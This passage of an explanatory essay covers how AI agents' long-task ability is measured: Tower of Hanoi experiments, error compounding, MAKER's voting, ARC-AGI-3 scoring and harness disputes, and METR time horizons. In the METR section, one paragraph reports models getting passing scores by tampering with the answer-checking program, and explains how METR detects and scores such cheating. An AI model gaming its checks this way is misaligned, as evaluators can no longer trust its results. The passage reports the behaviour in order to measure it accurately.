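Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deeper look-ahead but don't act on it. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. When a model writes a paragraph that mentions only the first move, the paragraph may include a judgment such as "this looks strong", which the model may have reached by looking further ahead. The short-sighted formula also counts the opponent's threats, so it partly accounts for how the opponent could reply.

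The comparison with people is weaker, because the models' search depths come from moves they wrote down, while the human depths are estimated with a fitted model. Neural networks can also look ahead without writing anything. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes work by Jenner and colleagues, who found representations of the best moves up to three moves ahead inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero. People also rely on shallow search when a game is unfamiliar, according to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026).

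### A long solution from a short rule

Song and colleagues measured empowerment on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Before the largest disk can move to the third peg, all the others must be on the middle one. Solving the puzzle with n disks therefore means moving n − 1 disks to the middle peg, moving the largest disk once, and moving the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves,

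M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Three disks take 7 moves, 10 disks take 1,023, and 20 disks take 1,048,575.

Yet a player who knows the right rule doesn't need to plan. With an even number of disks, the player moves the smallest disk one peg to the right on every odd-numbered move, going from the third peg back to the first. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. With an odd number of disks, the smallest disk moves in the opposite direction.

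### Apple's puzzles and the replies

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) reported that reasoning models failed completely on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and the tests also covered three other puzzles. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. All of these models have since had successors, so the sizes at which they failed are not a limit on current AI.

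Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and at larger sizes they almost never succeeded. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limit. When the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle, the models still failed at about the same size.

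Shojaee and colleagues suggested that reasoning models face a fundamental limit. Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Lawsen estimates that listing one move takes about ten. At that rate, the 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and the 13-disk solution about 82,000, but the models could write at most 64,000.

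Lawsen acknowledges that the failures began well below this limit, but argues that models cut their answers short on purpose. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That explains unfinished lists, but not wrong moves early in a list. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues left out puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that on the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first error came around move 40.

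Another objection concerned a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can't all get across, but the original test counted these cases as model failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes this objection too. It is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases. But the models mostly began to fail at three pairs, where the solution has only 11 crossings, so the impossible cases don't account for all their failures.

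Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would print the 15-disk solution, instead of listing the 32,767 moves. The models were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm conclusion. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for such puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning.

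Both sides are partly right. A model that writes a correct program has learned the rule from somewhere, and one that lists the moves correctly can apply the rule thousands of times. An agent with access to a computer could run the program instead of listing the moves itself, so failure on the list is poor evidence about what such an agent can achieve.

### How small errors add up

Execution reliability is the probability p of carrying out one step of a known plan correctly. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the result, the chance of completing a plan of n steps is pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 100-step plan about 37% of the time.

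The same formula gives the length of task that an agent can complete with a chosen probability s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln s / ln p.

For an even chance of success, s is 0.5:

| Reliability per step | Number of steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 7 |
| 99% | About 69 |
| 99.9% | About 693 |
| 99.99% | About 6,931 |

To have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, an agent must get each step right about 99.93% of the time. For the same chance of completing the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error, it can make no more than about one error per 1.5 million moves on average.

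Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests made of short questions can hide progress. Raising accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score on those steps, but makes the achievable task about ten times as long. They borrow the even-chance threshold from METR, an organisation that measures a task by how long it takes people.

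The Apple results show that the formula is only a first approximation. If the error rate were constant, with an even chance of a mistake by move 40, a model would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only about 58% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always completed them. So the error rate seems to have been higher on the larger puzzles. The formula also ignores correction, so an agent that can notice and undo its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts.

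### Carrying out a plan that somebody else supplies

The procedure in the prompt should have helped if the models' main difficulty had been working out how to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Sinha and colleagues therefore set out to measure execution alone, with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

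All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. However, even for the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, the chance of a run with no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers that the model sees at each turn. With a fully correct record, the largest models stayed nearly perfect, but small models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the record was part of the problem. When the record contained more wrong answers, all of these models made more mistakes, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with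 what came before, so mistakes in the record make further mistakes more likely.

Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing the earlier turns from the record also helped models that didn't reason in writing.

In another version of the task, the model received many words at once and had to give their total. The score is the largest number of words for which it was right at least 80% of the time:

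| Model (2025) | Words added correctly | Implied reliability per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The last column uses the formula above, which assumes that errors are independent. If they are, a difference of about 0.04 percentage points is enough for GPT-5 to go five times as far as Claude 4 Sonnet.

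Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle add these numbers in separate groups, so the task doesn't strictly require each step to build on the one before. It also gives the model no choices to make. A caller who wants a bridge built has to decide what to do if the bank refuses, and a model could add thousands of numbers correctly without being able to make that decision.

### A million moves without an error

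Five months after the Apple paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported that a system had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

The system, called MAKER, makes a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contains a general strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The request leaves out all the moves before that, so the model can't be misled by its earlier mistakes in them. With this setup, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the researchers added disks.

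MAKER also asks for each move several times and accepts an answer only when it is three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

If the model is right 99.9% of the time and gives one answer per move, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves. Voting reduces the error rate from one in a thousand to about one in a billion, which raises the chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle to 99.9%. If the model were right 99% of the time, the same voting would give only a 34% chance.

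The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the model regularly erred on some position, asking again would produce the same wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running 10,000 random steps twice, and the model never got the same step wrong both times. MAKER also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong. Even so, one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting.

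This is strong evidence that a system built from unreliable parts can carry out a very long plan. It doesn't test whether the system can make such a plan, because the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into single moves. They did this to separate execution from the insight needed to find a solution. They add that language models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies one. But the method depends on having a clear next step that the model will usually get right, and the caller with the telephone often has no such step.

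### Search, memory and accuracy

A long task can require search, memory or accuracy, and its length doesn't show which. Listing a thousand moves of the Tower of Hanoi requires little search, but the agent has to track the disks' positions and avoid slips. These two demands can be hard to separate, so *LEAD* (2026) has models return each move together with the position it produces. Researchers can then distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the position.

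Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but went wrong after about four moves in the river-crossing puzzle. Lawsen argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi leaves nothing to decide at each move. Shojaee and colleagues think familiarity matters more, because the web probably contains fewer worked examples of the river-crossing puzzle.

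Checker Jumping, another puzzle in "The Illusion of Thinking", supports the paper's argument. Two groups of checkers change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers on each side. The models were already failing with four on each side, which takes 24 moves, and giving them a procedure again made no meaningful difference. A short rule can remove the need for search, but an agent may still be bad at following a rule it has rarely seen.

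A four-in-a-row player may look five moves ahead before placing one piece, while someone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi can make more than a million moves without looking ahead. To test search, an examiner therefore needs problems for which the agent doesn't already have a rule, and these problems can be quite short.

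## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games scored by the number of actions

It is hard to find problems for which an agent has no ready-made rule when it has been trained on much of the internet. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, built his definition of intelligence around this difficulty in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any amount of skill through practice data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

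Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one learned in 50 games and the other in 5,000. Their tournament results wouldn't show this difference. The quick learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, unless they had a head start, such as years of playing a similar game. Legg and Hutter's measure would penalise the slow learner for rewards lost while learning, but it doesn't adjust for a head start.

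Along with his essay, Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on these puzzles and 90.4% on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, already suspected that models owed some of their success to practice. Its technical paper on the next test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that a company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. As evidence, the paper cites Google's Gemini 3, which referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning, as ARC's data files do, although the prompt had mentioned neither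 these codes nor ARC. Gemini had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training, though this doesn't show how much they helped.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation keeps the other 110 from the public, and uses 55 of these, the "semi-private" set, to test companies' models.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game uses some or all of these actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

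The public game ls20 begins with a small block in a maze. The player tries the keys and finds that four of them move the block. A symbol appears in the corner of the screen, and a similar one, turned a different way, marks a spot in the maze. Moving the block to that spot does nothing at first. When the block crosses a certain other square, the symbol in the corner rotates. Once the two symbols match, the block can enter the marked spot, which ends the level. A bar on the screen shrinks with every move, and the player loses one of three lives when it runs out.

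Random key presses win this first level once in 355 attempts. The designers accept this rate because opening levels serve as tutorials. They allow at most one random win in 10,000 attempts on the other levels. Later levels are difficult because the player must combine several earlier discoveries.

In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the examiner states the goal and the agent shows that it knows how to pursue it. A player of the game ls20 also has to guess the goal, and doesn't learn whether the guess is right until the level ends.

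### Computing a score

For each level that an agent completes, the score compares its number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²).

The formula in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%. But the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give the maximum as 115%.

To set the baseline, the foundation had about ten members of the public play each game for the first time. For each level, it ranks the players who completed it from fewest actions to most and uses the middle player's action count (the third of five, or the third of four).

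If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores 1%. Restarting a level also counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), so an agent can't experiment and then restart to clear its action count.

Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The score for a game is the weighted average over all its levels, with zeros for the unfinished ones, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The overall score is the average over all games. Here are three imaginary players in a game with five levels:

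| Player | Levels completed | Actions per level | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical finisher | All five | Same as the baseline | 100% |
| Slow finisher | All five | Twice the baseline | 25% |
| Quick starter | First three | Same as the baseline | 40% |

The quick starter scores higher than the slow finisher, even though only the slow finisher wins the game. That ranking makes sense for a test of learning speed, but it is misleading as a measure of which goals an agent can reach.

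A level's weight depends only on its position in the game, even though some levels take many more actions than others. In the game vc33, level 1 takes fewer than five actions and level 6 takes about 50. The foundation chose not to weight levels by length so that a few wasted actions on a long level wouldn't outweigh the results on all the short ones.

To save money, the foundation also stops an agent on any level where it has used five times the human median number of moves. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that slow could earn at most 4% for the level. But the levels come in order, so an agent that needs six times the median to understand the first level never reaches the later ones, even if it could have finished them quickly.

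### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation reports that humans can solve every game, while the best models at release scored below 1%. These figures measure different things. The models' figure is an average efficiency score, while the human figure means that at least two people completed each game. The foundation required this before including a game, and kept 135 of the 414 candidates it tested.

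On average, individual people fell well short of 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the public games. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Across the 25 games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. These records contradict Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%.

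The baseline leaves out everyone who failed, so a score of 100% represents typical play among people who succeeded, which is well above what an average person achieves. The forum post *momom2's shortform* points out this omission and calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation arranged its statistics to get a striking result. That is too harsh, since the foundation publishes its rules and its data.

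The testers also had reasons to stop early. They had 90 minutes for a series of games, were prompted to finish each game once they had spent 20 minutes on it, and earned a bonus of only $5 for each one they completed. With more time, some would probably have finished more games.

### From half a percent to 99.9%

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports the launch scores, including 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the highest, and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The baseline was then the second-best human player. The foundation later changed it to the median player, because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard, and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. In the April revision of the paper, Opus 4.6 has the highest score at 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%, but the gaps are too small to rank the models. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%,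 which an easier baseline alone can't explain.

Scores on the semi-private games then rose quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

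The last two rows come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *AI #197*, by thezvi, has since described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. A newer model could raise the score on the Provider Adapter harness by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

Some of the rise came from better descriptions of the games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. Astra invented a shorthand for each game. In a game where the player adjusts the lengths of coloured parts, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". An examiner can read parts of Astra's world model from such notes instead of inferring them from its choices between carefully designed goals.

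### What the two harnesses change

A model plays ARC-AGI-3 through a series of requests. Each request contains a record of the game, and the model replies with an action. The harness determines what the record contains.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official harness as it worked in July. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning but let it see its past moves and the short notes in its replies. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold no more than 42 screens. Astra wrote one of its notes at frame 708 of its game, when the record could no longer hold most of the earlier screens.

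ARC Prize now calls its common test setup the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. OpenAI already offered both features to its customers.

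The difference is larger than the effect of letting Astra reason for longer:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's setup than with maximum effort in the standard one. With no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so the gain at that setting presumably comes mainly from how the adapter keeps and condenses the conversation.

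TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because those scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

In OpenAI's own experiment, retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The 38.3% isn't directly comparable to Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from the harder semi-private games, though The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two.

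### Is memory part of the agent?

OpenAI trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning, so it argues that a model that forgets its reasoning after every move isn't the system people use. The human testers had an equivalent advantage, since a person who has worked out that the symbol is a key still remembers it on the next move.

The argument for the Standard harness is that models can only be compared under the same conditions. The harness also gives a model all the information it needs and a place to write notes, which ARC Prize believes should be enough for a future AGI. On this view, deciding what to remember is part of the test, so an agent that relies on its maker's software to decide has had help with the test.

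The original paper went further and announced that official scores would use no harness. This was reasonable because harnesses can contain their designers' knowledge of the games. One harness, built at Duke University, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The foundation also released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, but it would be useless in any new game.

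Chollet later changed his standard, telling critics that testers may not use a harness built for ARC-AGI-3 or containing knowledge of its format, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

That is a sensible place to draw the line, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about doors, keys or mazes, and they helped on many kinds of hidden games. The Duke harness helped on some games but not others. Memory that an agent carries from task to task is part of the agent when we measure which goals it can reach. The Standard score is a narrower measure of how well a model copes when it can keep only the notes it writes.

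It is less clear what to count when an agent can also run programs. A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against the screen. Astra wrote these tools itself, so they are evidence of its ability. But the human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, and ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

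### Saturated, but not AGI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and gives only the 99.9% score as evidence. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". These statements are compatible. A test is saturated when it can no longer distinguish better systems from worse ones, which is true of the Provider Adapter results, although 37 points remain on the Standard harness. Whether a system is AGI depends on what the test doesn't measure.

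The technical paper defined beating the benchmark as matching human action efficiency, averaged over all the private games. Astra has done this on the semi-private set, and ARC Prize accepts that it surpassed human parity by this measure. On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

ARC Prize's caution would be more convincing if it had been as careful about the opposite inference. When it published the human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A wide gap on simple games was good evidence that models lacked an ability people have. That evidence is now gone, so anyone who still thinks AI falls short of general intelligence needs other evidence.

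### Actions are counted, but thinking is free

The score counts only actions that affect the game. An agent can reason for an hour before pressing a key, or try a million sequences of moves in its own model of the game, without adding to its count. The paper argues that counting actions penalises brute force, but this holds only when the agent tries the moves in the game itself. An agent that has learned the rules can still search exhaustively in its model. If the model is correct, this search works as well as one in the game because the rules are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

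People and models therefore face different incentives. Pressing a key takes a person a fraction of a second, so trying something is often easier than thinking about it. The testers' bonus was for finishing, although some restarted levels to improve their efficiency. A model that reasons at length before each action will tend to take fewer actions even if it learns no faster. Astra's lead over the human median is good evidence that it learns from very little experience, but weaker evidence that it learns more efficiently than people overall.

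Dollar costs give a rough idea of what the action count omits. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The price of computing may fall quickly, so the gap reflects costs in September 2026 more than any lasting difference.

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI models even after the models could finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually finishes in about as many actions as a person. For these models, the action count adds little information beyond which levels they completed.

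The count also excludes what the agent learned before the game began, although prior knowledge is half of Chollet's argument. ARC-AGI-3 deals with this indirectly, by keeping games secret and making them unlike one another. Before accepting a pair of games, the designers checked whether a program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. These precautions work only if developers haven't trained their models on large numbers of imitation games, which nobody outside the companies can verify. The foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests.

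### Games from one studio

Two games can need very different programs and still share their designers' habits. A single studio made all 135 games, and every one has levels, an easy opening and a definite way to win. The winner of a 2025 trial competition exploited one such regularity by using a small neural network to learn which actions change the picture and trying those first. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games without having to work out what the games were about. The trial games came before the final version, and the designers have since tested the levels against random play, but an agent can still benefit from expecting shared features such as an easy opening and a definite way to win.

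The range of goals is also narrow. Every goal is an arrangement of a small grid that ends a level, and the games have no people to persuade and no accidents. A person who completes a whole game typically needs about eight minutes, which is short compared with the tasks in METR's tests, which measure a task's length by how long people take to do it. ARC Prize says that the fixed rules and closed-ended goals don't represent the complexity of the real world.

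A player of ARC-AGI-3 can also count on each game being solvable, because the foundation discards any game that fewer than two testers completed. But the council may never approve the bridge that the caller wants built, so the caller has to judge when to keep ringing and when to try to get a ferry instead.

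## METR's time horizon: chains measured in human working time

A person can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in minutes, while getting a bridge built takes years. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed using the time people need for a task as a scale of capability. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each one.

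A one-second AGI would beat people at recognising objects and answering trivia questions. A one-hour AGI would also beat them at sitting exams, diagnosing patients and learning the rules of new games. A one-month AGI would also beat them at founding a startup or writing an operating system. Ngo says a one-year AGI would be better at "basically everything", because he thinks people can nearly always divide longer projects into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole.

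Ngo expected long tasks to be hard for AI because even people struggle to stay on course for long, and because training on long tasks takes more time and compute. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs. He guessed, very roughly, that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, or double about every five and a half months.

Nobody has tested an AI against experts on most cognitive tasks, so t is unknown for every current system. Sinha and colleagues borrowed their even-chance threshold from METR, an organisation that measures something narrower that it can test.

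### How METR finds a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and publishes later results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. As with ARC-AGI-3's baseline, people who fail don't affect the result. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking the task for faults.

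A model then attempts the same tasks, more than a hundred in all, six times each. It works through a harness, and a program scores the result. METR fits a curve to the scores:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

- P(t) is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time t.
- h is the 50% time horizon.
- k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For a model with an h of two hours and a k of 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so lengthening a task from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from one minute to two.

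A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

### From 3.5 minutes to a working week

METR's 50% horizons have grown about 270-fold in three years. Except for the first and last rows, the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

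| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55) |

The intervals are wide because METR can locate the 50% point only if the model fails enough tasks in its suite. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its limit was. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

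The growth is rapid even allowing for this uncertainty. Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours takes about eight doublings, or one every 4.4 months. The doubling time is 5.0 months if the true figure for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours, and 3.6 months if it is 55 hours.

Changes in method have also changed the measured horizons. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks and about three hours on the larger set that METR adopted in January 2026. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. With a four-month doubling time, a 20% drop equals little more than a month of progress.

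Cheating has a larger effect. A model can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that checks the answer. METR uses software to look for such runs and then has several people review them. In June 2026 it published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring the cheating, and considered none of them robust. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, completes 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the rest. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success and 50% if the examiner discards those attempts. When the fitted curve is shallow, such differences change the horizon a lot.

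Estimates of the doubling time also depend on the starting date:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original paper | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2019, January 2026 estimate | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, January 2026 estimate | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024, January 2026 estimate | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

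The three January estimates come from METR (2026), which re-measured only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier series. An estimate based on a short recent period can respond quickly to a real acceleration, but one or two unusual models can distort it. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. Progress therefore seems to have sped up, though the 89-day estimate was probably too short.

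In November 2026, METR replaced its overstretched suite with the one described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which adds much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The 3.6-month doubling time comes from the same article.

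### What happens during the hours

A long task may just be many short ones, so METR tries to choose tasks that people can't easily split into independent parts. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

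That is closer to a causal chain, because each result affects what the agent should do next. But working time doesn't measure the number of links. Two programmers may each spend a day on a fault, one making fifty small repairs and the other reading code until they find a single cause. METR also explains that models are fast partly because they take fewer actions than people. Models often write a program in one go where a person would write a little, run it and revise. So the same task can be a long chain for the person whose working time sets the task's length, and a short one for the model.

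A commenter on Ngo's post raised a related objection by comparing two month-long jobs. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person a month because there is so much to read, and the commenter expected AI to manage it soon. The other job was designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The commenter had spent a month or two on such a design, developing concepts that nobody had written down, and thought language models could never do this without new algorithms. Ngo replied that an expert who spends a month on a summary also explores a web of ideas, so AI would take longer to match the quality of that summary. He agreed that month-long tasks wouldn't all become possible at once, but expected them to do so closer together than people would otherwise guess.

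Models have improved a lot since that exchange, and the prediction about lidar now looks much less likely to hold. The distinction is still useful because reading takes time without requiring many decisions, while in the lidar project each idea depended on earlier ones.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation in 2025 for why models fail more often at longer tasks. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, he supposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. This is the compounding-error formula from the Tower of Hanoi, with minutes in place of moves. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

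P(t) = 2^(−t/h).

A single measured horizon fixes all the others in Ord's model, because it has one adjustable number, while METR's curve has two. Setting P(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have a 99% horizon of less than two minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

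The model's prediction about 80% horizons can be tested against the ones METR reports. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 below come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
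| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | At least 5 hours | About 4 hours |

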